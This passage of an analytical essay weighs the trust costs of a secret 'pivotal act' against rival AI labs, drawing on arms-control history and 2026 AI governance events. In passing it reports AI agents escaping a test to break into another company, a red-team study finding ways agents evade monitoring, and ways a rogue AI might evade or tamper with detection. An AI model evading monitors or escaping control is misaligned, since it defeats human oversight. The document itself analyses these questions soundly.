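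These questions measure worry and attention, not trust in OpenAI. The change also can't be credited to one event, because too much else happened in those months, including calls from the heads of leading laboratories to slow down. But the figures do cast doubt on the idea that the public had stopped reacting to bad news about AI.

A supporter of pivotal acts could argue that exposure may help the cooperative route. After an AI company's systems attacked another company, there was an outside investigation, several pauses and more public interest in regulation. If exposure does help, D could be zero or even negative. This is possible, and dismissing it would mean ignoring the best recent example of an exposed intrusion by AI.

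But people respond to an accident differently from a deliberate attack. The break-in made safety advocates more believable because they had warned that AI agents might escape control. If those advocates had ordered it, the public would have learned that the danger came from the people warning about it. OpenAI could promise better safeguards and ask outsiders to check them. If a group that had meant to disable its rivals offered better safeguards, the rivals would still fear its intentions.

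Trust between OpenAI and those who check its work was under strain by the autumn. On October 9 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that all three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

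Either account supports the reply to some extent, since trust in such a relationship can break down without any pivotal act. But the relationship continued. On October 22 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's systems. They reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the two began their work. The company now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. To get that result, OpenAI had to trust two outsiders with detailed knowledge of its weaknesses, and it would have had little reason to do so if it suspected that they might exploit them.

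## Whether trust would matter in a crisis

The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring had three weeks, and nobody was in immediate danger while they worked. Supporters of pivotal acts can argue that trust of this kind is useful in calm periods but would stop mattering in an emergency. One version of the argument is that events would move too fast for negotiation. If an AI had escaped its owners' control and could do irreversible damage within days, the outcome would depend on who had the means to stop it. The other version is that fear and self-interest would make rivals cooperate without trust. A government that expected its whole population to die would accept help from anyone, even a laboratory that had once tried to disable its AI projects.

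These two versions are hard to combine, because one assumes there would be no time to cooperate and the other assumes everyone would cooperate. Each also has a consequence its supporters may not want.

If a crisis is too fast for new agreements, only arrangements made beforehand can help, such as an emergency procedure for shutting down data centres. Critch wants humanity to have something like this. Governments would first have to agree on who could give the order and whose computers it covered, and agreement would be much harder after they discovered a private plan to do the same thing in secret. So even in a fast crisis, people would depend on trust built years earlier.

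If fear would bring rivals together, the world's chances without a pivotal act are better than they look today. A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* said Critch and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether any workable strategy could stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies people find acceptable at a given time. A frightening event can widen that range within weeks, and governments might then do by law what had seemed to need a secret act. In the hopeful case, where the trust loss is only 0.05, the break-even probability is 0.13, but it would be 0.23 if fear also raised the baseline from 0.5 to 0.65.

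The strength of the objection depends on what people would need trust for in a crisis. They would need it to believe a warning and follow instructions, and rivals would need it to accept a deal.

### Believing a warning

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is about to become uncontrollable, and a laboratory then warns them that it is. How far they should change their minds depends on how much likelier the laboratory was to give that warning if the danger was real than if it was not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

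odds after = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

A 10 percent chance of real danger is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If officials think the laboratory would sound the alarm 90 percent of the time in a real danger and 9 percent of the time otherwise, an alarm is 10 times as likely when the danger is real. Hearing one would raise the odds to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53 percent.

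Suppose officials had caught the same laboratory a year earlier preparing to disable its competitors. They still expect it to warn them of a real danger 90 percent of the time. But they think it would also raise a false alarm 60 percent of the time, because an alarm would excuse its earlier conduct and might get the government to stop its competitors. The ratio falls to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the officials' belief rises only to about 14 percent. A government that would order a halt at 40 percent would therefore act on the first warning but not on the second, even though the danger and the wording are the same.

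| Belief before the warning | After a trusted warning (ratio 10) | After a discredited warning (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 53% | 14% |
| 50% | 91% | 60% |

The bottom row gives the reply some support. Once officials can see enough signs of a disaster to think it as likely as not, even a discredited warning leaves them fairly worried. Trust most affects whether they act while the danger is still hard to see, which is also when they have the most time.

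A group that had risked prison to stop dangerous AI would presumably believe its own warnings. That would not help officials much, because they would need to know whether the group was right. Frightened people can sincerely raise many false alarms, and a group that wanted power for itself might have made the same attempt.

Other people could also give the warning. Six independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, are together slightly more convincing than one source with a ratio of 10. But if officials blamed the whole field for the attempt, they would suspect the six of working together and give their combined warning little more weight than a single one. Evidence that officials can test for themselves would work better, because its weight depends on the test rather than on who supplied it.

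### The cryptography disclosures

In 2026 AI companies had to pass urgent information of roughly this kind to the US government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

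*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google also took part, to a lesser extent. The government asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two anonymous sources who say that all three paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and helps to protect its systems, publicly urged a faster move to newer cryptography. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, links that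 call to what the companies had told the agency.

The companies took a risk by reporting their findings, since the news gave the government a reason to restrict their work. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive research and to require that it see important findings first. The companies already had a working relationship with the administration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September six of them had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

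A supporter of the reply can explain most of this without appealing to trust. The companies' own systems rely on the weakened cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now rushing to replace it by the middle of 2027. The NSA employs some of the world's best code-breakers, so it could check the mathematics itself. But each side had to trust the other to keep quiet until defenders were ready. If officials had believed one of the companies was planning to attack its competitors, they would have wondered what else its models had found and might have tried to seize the models instead of asking for a pause.

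The public part of the warning went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, in the first days of December, seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged. The companies and the White House then coordinated their statements, and an official assured people that they did not need to hoard food. If a warning from credible companies and a cooperative government could cause this much confusion, one from a disgraced laboratory would probably cause more. The episode is weaker evidence about warnings between rival countries, because the companies confided in their own government and the secrecy was partly meant to keep China out.

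### Following instructions

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study whether people who trust more cope better in an emergency. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for conditions its government could not easily change, including income, altitude, population density and the seasonal risk of pneumonia. They then looked for factors that were associated with lower adjusted rates.

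Countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness did no better than others. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that most people can be trusted, had fewer infections. If these relationships are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 percent (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8). Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4).

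These correlations may not be causal. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so they could not tell which one mattered. About 61 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Some of the trust surveys also took place during the pandemic, when people may have trusted their government because it was handling the virus well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this last problem by using American survey data from 2002 to 2018. It also links higher trust to fewer deaths, though this too is only a correlation.

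Speed also seems to matter. In the richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, more trusting populations had higher vaccination rates. But when Bollyky and colleagues looked at how sharply people reduced their movements, they reported a link with low corruption but not with either kind of trust. People can stay at home within days of an order, whereas vaccination took many months. This fits the idea that trust matters less at the very start of an emergency, when people are frightened and the instructions are simple.

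The larger of the two estimates concerns trust between ordinary people, which a laboratory's failed plot would hardly affect. Trust in government would suffer mainly if the government had taken part. Far fewer people would also have to obey an emergency halt to AI than have to obey pandemic rules. A government can order a few dozen companies to stop and send officers to their data centres, but it cannot watch every household to enforce pandemic rules. The reply is therefore strongest here, at least within one country. To stop data centres abroad, a government would need another government's consent.

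### Accepting a deal with a rival

A country that stops its AI projects while a rival secretly continues could lose badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 3 if both sides keep an agreement, loses 6 if the rival cheats and gets 0 if there is no agreement. If q is its estimate of the chance that the rival will keep its word, signing is worthwhile when

3q − 6(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above two-thirds. If an exposed attempt lowers q from 0.75 to 0.4, the government will refuse to sign.

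If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 6 to 1, signing is worthwhile whenever q is above one-quarter, and the government can sign even after the exposed attempt. Inspection may also raise q, because a rival that expects inspectors to catch it gains less by cheating. The best argument for the reply is that rivals need much less trust if they can check on each other, provided that inspections can be made to work for AI and both sides let the inspectors in.

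The other way to make a deal possible is to restore q. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains how states can do this with costly signals. Saying "we are peaceful" proves nothing, because an aggressive state would say it too. A signal is informative if a trustworthy state would be willing to send it and an untrustworthy one would find it too damaging or dangerous. Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been very reluctant to do that.

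Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A group that had attempted a pivotal act would have trouble meeting this condition, because it had just shown that it would rather act alone than risk relying on others. To reassure its rivals, it would have to do something that nobody planning a second attempt would do, such as handing its most powerful systems to outsiders with the authority to shut them down. Even then, the rivals might suspect it of keeping a copy.

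In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. The result is encouraging, but volunteers playing a game have much less to fear than governments do.

States can also reassure each other with smaller sacrifices. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which simply keeping up a cooperative public story is reassuring. Contrary to the usual view of such talk, the story carries information, because a hostile state must sacrifice something to hide its real policy. If that is right, an exposed attempt could harm laboratories that had nothing to do with it. Rivals who learned that one safety-minded laboratory had kept up a friendly story while preparing an attack would have less reason to be reassured when the others sounded friendly.

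### The spy plane and the summit

An exposed secret operation has wrecked negotiations between nuclear powers before. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris two weeks later. They planned to discuss divided Germany, a possible arms control or nuclear test ban treaty, and how to ease tensions, according to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*.

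On May 5 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down an American plane. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* quotes him calling the flight an "aggressive provocation aimed at wrecking the summit conference". He did not mention that the pilot was alive. The American government claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot. President Eisenhower had to admit to the spying. According to the National Park Service, he reportedly told an aide, "I would like to resign." In Paris Khrushchev demanded an apology, did not get one and walked out. The following month Soviet negotiators also abandoned disarmament talks.

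Khrushchev had known about the flights for years. Soviet radar had tracked U-2s since 1956, and Moscow had protested privately. In 1960 the rest of the world also found out, and saw the American government lie. This fits Carson's finding that rival powers often hide each other's secret operations, and it suggests that a pivotal-act attempt might damage trust less if only another government discovered it than if it reached the newspapers.

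The loss was also smaller than it first appeared. The two sides were so far apart on Berlin that the summit might have failed anyway. Separate talks on a test ban continued, and neither country tested nuclear weapons again until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed.

Trust was very low in October 1962, when another U-2 photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba after Soviet officials had assured Washington that they would put no offensive weapons there. Within two weeks, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for President Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. This is good evidence that frightened rivals can cooperate even when one has just caught the other lying.

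Inspection replaced some of the missing trust. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors to Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships and American aircraft photographed them. But another part of the deal depended on a private promise. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months but could not say so publicly. Khrushchev got no written guarantee, so he had to trust the Kennedys to do it. The missiles were gone by the following April.

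In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes at a distance, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviet government would accept fewer inspections than American negotiators wanted, partly because it suspected that inspectors would spy. Even after a crisis had frightened both sides into cooperating, their agreement covered mainly what each could check from outside. AI training is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, because it happens inside buildings, where outsiders can't easily observe it.

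The recovery had help that a safety-minded group might not get. Khrushchev had said he would wait for a new American president, and the one he dealt with in 1963 had not approved the 1960 flight. Each leader also controlled the weapons he was bargaining over, while a misaligned AI might be under nobody's control. The missile crisis could easily have ended in nuclear war, so its peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how often fear produces a deal in time.

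### Whether an AI crisis would allow three years

The test ban came a little more than three years after the failed summit. There may be less time with AI. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell cybersecurity, and attacks on hospitals and water systems are far less serious than extinction. But the companies and the government also needed to settle the cryptography disclosures within about half a year. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman only a little over three years before those disclosures became public.

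The break-even formula can include the time between exposure and the crisis. Suppose that an exposed attempt lowers the baseline by 0.35 if the crisis comes at once, and that each year of good behaviour before the crisis halves the damage. This rate is invented, and there might be no recovery at all after a second scandal.

| When the crisis comes after the exposed attempt | Remaining D | Break-even p in the hopeful case |
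|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| After six months | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| After three years | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The trust objection loses most of its force if trust has three years to recover, but rather little if it has only six months. Many people favour a pivotal act because they expect dangerous AI soon, and the sooner they expect it, the less they can rely on a recovery like the one between 1960 and 1963. They could still argue that a crisis so close leaves little hope for cooperation anyway.

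## Whether cooperation would fail anyway

An exposed attempt reduces trust, which matters here because it makes cooperation possible. If laboratories and governments were never going to stop dangerous AI together, losing their trust would matter little. This reply amounts to lowering the baseline B, which also caps the trust loss D. In the earlier example, that cut the break-even probability from 0.51 to 0.23.

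People argued about whether cooperation would fail anyway mostly in 2022, when few senior politicians talked about superintelligence. By December 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, and the heads of several leading laboratories had backed a slower pace. Some of each side's expectations can now be compared with what happened.

### Short timelines and slow institutions

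Soares would like a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he says that because none exists, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be closest to the technology. He expects a plan designed by committee to go badly, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today. But he says in a footnote that although a single global project is out of reach, "more modest coordination efforts may well succeed".

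Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, gave a fuller argument in comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process finished first. He also expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. Each extra partner or approval would slow the careful projects further, so they would either finish too late or skip safety work to catch up.

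Bensinger therefore separates two meanings of "safer". In the early weeks of COVID-19, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many tests for the virus. This reduced the risk of harm from a bad test, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. Likewise, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but others may still cause one. This is a good point, and the break-even formula already allows for it, because B includes every catastrophe that happens while the group holds back.

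Bensinger's premise about speed looks weaker than it did. Karpf (2026), who is no admirer of Anthropic, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is currently winning the AI race. A laboratory that stresses safety has evidently not fallen hopelessly behind. Bensinger could answer that a company able to win such a race is not being careful in the sense he meant.

In 2022, it was harder to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that shared processes sound gentle only because nobody spells them out. Critch's example was a network that would shut down any computer running a rogue AI. One commenter asked how the network could recognise a rogue AI. If it acted on weak evidence, it would shut down ordinary computers, and if it waited for strong evidence, a clever AI would evade it. Regular updates might improve its detection, but each update would give an AI another chance to tamper with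 it. Another commenter agreed that a pivotal process would be preferable if one existed, but knew of no proposal as concrete as a surprise act by one group.

### How long arms control took

In the comments on Soares's post, Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, wrote that planning a pivotal act was dangerous and that nobody yet knew how feasible a worldwide collaboration was. Bensinger asked how anyone would prevent a catastrophe once a person could train a deadly AGI on a home computer. He thought most hopes for governance needed something like fifty years in which people could live with human-level AI, watch it go wrong and correct their laws, but he expected between one and five years. He compared this to the board game Go, where the best AI went from being unable to beat any professional in a standard game to being unbeatable by any professional in less than a year.

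Belfield replied that major states would be able to get dangerous AI first, then smaller states and large companies, and finally individuals. He argued that the major states could therefore agree among themselves first, then set rules against proliferation, and then regulate companies and individuals. He also thought fifty years was too pessimistic and cited durations from arms control.

| Agreement | Belfield's dates | Time taken | Why AI might take longer |
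|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet nuclear arms limits | Main ideas around 1960, agreement in 1972 | About 12 years | Each side could count many of the other's weapons from satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal in August 1968, signature in 1972 | Under 4 years | It had no inspections |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | Concluded in 2010 | About 2 years | It built on an earlier treaty with inspections |

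Belfield concluded that two states can agree on arms control with monitoring in less than five years. He added that the nuclear talks might have begun sooner if the Soviet Union had not invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the day before they were due to start. The delay also supports the trust objection, because a single hostile act by one party held up an agreement that both wanted.

His examples refute the fifty-year figure, but they don't show that a new AI treaty would take two years. The quickest renewed an arrangement that inspectors already knew how to carry out. The biological weapons treaty was quick partly because its drafters left out verification, and the Soviet Union then breached it with a large secret weapons programme. An agreement to stop superintelligence would need strong verification from the start, and its parties would have no earlier version to copy.

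Belfield also suggested that AI in 2022 was roughly where nuclear weapons were in early 1962. People had identified the danger, but there had been no crisis like the one over Cuba, no hotline and no talks on limits. AI now has rough counterparts to the crisis and the hotline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel in September. The first nuclear limits came nine years after the hotline. At the same pace, limits on AI would come in 2035, which is much too late if Bensinger was right about the danger.

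### Safety from many small changes

Another commenter under Critch's post questioned whether safety needs any single decisive step. They said the definition of a pivotal act excludes useful ideas, such as a process that gets another 20 percent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Many small changes like this might together make the world safer.

In the earlier hypothetical of twenty AI projects, each with an independent 5 percent risk, the chance that all would turn out safely was 36 percent. If better tests, security and regulation cut each project's risk to 1 percent, that chance rises to 82 percent without anyone shutting a project down. But if one project ignores these measures and carries a 50 percent risk, the chance falls to 41 percent, even with the other nineteen at 1 percent. Such small changes work well if nearly every project adopts them, but supporters of pivotal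 acts expect that too few will.

Bensinger compared the problem to a lock that needs a very specific key, so many modest efforts might never open it. The other commenter thought that Bensinger and MIRI generally expected progress to come in jumps and therefore looked for solutions that did too. Bensinger estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2 to 5 percent chance that pivotal processes are what save it. The commenter gave about the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts.

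The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period without anyone taking a decisive step. They could speed up alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of how dangerous unaligned AI is. They could also repair weak points in computer networks and take the easiest opportunities to make money, which would leave an escaped unaligned AI fewer ways to gain power quickly.

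Events since then fit parts of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He also names the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two things that persuaded him to seek a slowdown, so it was a convincing demonstration. However, the systems responsible were badly behaved and had broken out of a test, while Christiano's route needs laboratories to have many aligned systems before the unaligned ones become too strong.

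### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed plan for the halt that the institute now campaigns for. The team thanks Soares and Bensinger, who had both been very doubtful about institutions, for feedback, but cautions that reviewers may not endorse the result. It also writes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so better politics does not explain why MIRI turned from pivotal acts to treaties.

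Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which could take decades. The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of the computing involved.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many.
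- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The coalition would check compliance mainly through the chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of suppliers. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from insiders, and would track new ones as they leave the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to confirm that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

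Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

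This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness but also confirms part of it, because a shared process detailed enough to work involves coercion. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and if they still pursued superintelligence, members could disrupt their projects. Unlike the targets of a pivotal act, a country could avoid that force by obeying published rules.

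MIRI's team assumes that China and the United States will suspect each other of hiding chips, yet both would have to open their most valuable data centres to foreign inspectors. If either government had recently found an American laboratory preparing to disable its AI projects, it might suspect the inspectors of gathering information for another attempt.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a position between relying on governments to agree to a halt and wanting one group to stop all the others. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the attempt, covertly at first and openly if that fails. If every major state understands this, none has much to gain from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine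 of mutual assured destruction.

Such a balance requires less goodwill than a treaty, because each state relies on its rivals' fear of sabotage. But states would still need to understand one another fairly well. A government has to notice when a rival is nearing a decisive lead, which is difficult when the important progress happens in software. If it misjudges, it may attack a harmless project or act too late against a dangerous one. It also needs its rivals to believe that its sabotage will stop at the AI project. Deterrence is less effective against accidents, since a developer that believes its system is safe may not think it is doing anything its rivals would punish.

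A pivotal act fits badly into this arrangement because other governments would see it as the bid for dominance they had promised to stop. An exposed attempt could therefore set off the preventive conflict that *Demonstrating Restraint* warns about, a harm that is a separate term, h, in the break-even formula.

A supporter of pivotal acts might reply that states which already expect sabotage from each other have little trust to lose. That is partly right, but they expect it from governments, in response to a threat they have been warned about. A company that had promised to share its safety work and was secretly preparing an attack would be a new kind of danger, and every government would have to consider whether other companies were doing the same.

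### The record up to December 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies acted before governments did. On July 28, about a week after the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter about AI that automates AI research. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition was too intense for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace. The letter had 1,134 signatures by the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171.

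The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), published on a Chinese technology site, adds that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter. It contrasts this with the 2023 call for a pause, which came mainly from outside the leading laboratories and had no result. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the new letter on the day it appeared, even though his chief scientist had signed it.

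The letter calls only for the ability to slow down, which is much easier to support than an actual slowdown. Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would require the government's help with legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, and he says explicitly that he does not mean a halt.

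White describes the reactions to Amodei's plan in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, and Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering". Even Anthropic had not cooperated consistently with governments, since it had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company in front. He accepts that regulation is needed, so his distrust of Amodei leads him to oppose letting Amodei decide how to slow down, rather than slowing down itself.

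Governments followed within two weeks. After a three-day summit in Washington, China and the US announced a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on AI due in November and faster work on military crisis communications, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. Two days later, China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

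US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare how they test models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The tone was warm, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip restrictions would test the relationship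 again.

Trump's position is hard to read. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the September summit he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In October he announced a task force on AI. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A treaty needs steadier support than this, but a president who changes his mind so often could come to favour one, particularly after another frightening incident.

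The table compares these steps with what MIRI's draft would require.

| Requirement in the draft | Closest thing by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint limits on training | None. OpenAI paused some of its own training twice, for less than four weeks in total |
| Joint tracking of chips | None. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China |
| Inspectors in data centres | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to outside evaluators they accept |
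| Limits on dangerous research | US officials asked companies to pause work on code-breaking |
| Communication between rivals | The US–China incident channel |
| Penalties for countries that cheat | None |

MIRI's team proposes to reach its agreement in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency. The two countries took a small first step of that kind about two months after the break-in, much faster than Bensinger's picture of slow consensus would suggest. But so far everyone has agreed only to measures that require little sacrifice. No company has slowed down because a rival promised to do the same, and no government has accepted a limit on its own AI.

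This record counts against the view that cooperation has almost no chance, because several events that pessimists in 2022 thought very unlikely have happened. It gives much less support to the view that a binding agreement has an even chance of arriving in time. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and every treaty in Belfield's table took at least about two years. The record is not enough to set an exact value for B.

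### When mistrust is the obstacle

If cooperation is already unlikely to succeed, there is less for an exposed attempt to destroy. But people who agree on how unlikely it is may still disagree about the value of trust if they have different reasons for their pessimism.

Suppose a safe outcome happens if and only if there is both political will and enough trust to make an agreement work. B, the baseline chance of a safe outcome, is then the chance of enough will multiplied by the chance of enough trust. To use invented numbers, one pessimist thinks governments don't care enough about the danger, and puts will at 0.25 and trust at 0.8. Another thinks they care but fear that rivals will cheat, and puts will at 0.8 and trust at 0.25. Both get a baseline of 0.2. Now suppose an exposed attempt lowers the chance of enough trust by 0.2.

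| | Will is scarce | Trust is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Baseline after an exposed attempt | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Trust loss D | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Break-even p | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Baseline if the group builds trust instead (up by 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Break-even p compared with building trust | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The attempt does about three times as much damage where trust is scarce. The last row matters more, because the formula compares an attempt with doing nothing, but a group capable of a pivotal act could instead use its skill and reputation to make an agreement possible, for example by developing better ways to check on data centres. If mistrust is the main obstacle, that work is very valuable, and an attempt has to meet a much higher threshold to be the better choice.

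These results depend on an exposed attempt removing a fixed amount of trust. If it instead halved trust from any starting level, D and the loss would both be 0.1 for each pessimist. The threshold compared with building trust would still differ, at 0.20 where will is scarce and 0.36 where trust is scarce.

Some of the obstacles to cooperation in the 2026 record depend on distrust, and others don't. Trump's wish to stay ahead, the profits at stake and the belief that the danger is a hoax would hinder an agreement even between countries that trusted each other completely, and an exposed attempt would do little to make these worse. But the employees' letter describes companies and countries that are afraid to slow down alone, and MIRI's team says its draft needs so much checking because trust is lacking. China's charge of fearmongering is also partly a claim about motives. A government that suspects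 American companies of using safety to hold others back would feel certain of it if it caught one of them trying to shut down its laboratories.

The reply is right to cap the loss, since an exposed attempt can't ruin an agreement that was never coming. The reply is strongest for someone who expects cooperation to fail because of indifference, greed or lack of time. It is weaker, and may even become an argument against an attempt, for someone who thinks that rivals would like to stop but can't rely on each other.

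### Cooperation after a success

Pessimism about cooperation can also be a reason to expect less benefit from a pivotal act that works. Many imagined acts would only delay the danger, and people would then have to agree on how to use the extra time. An act that ended the danger permanently would not need cooperation afterward.

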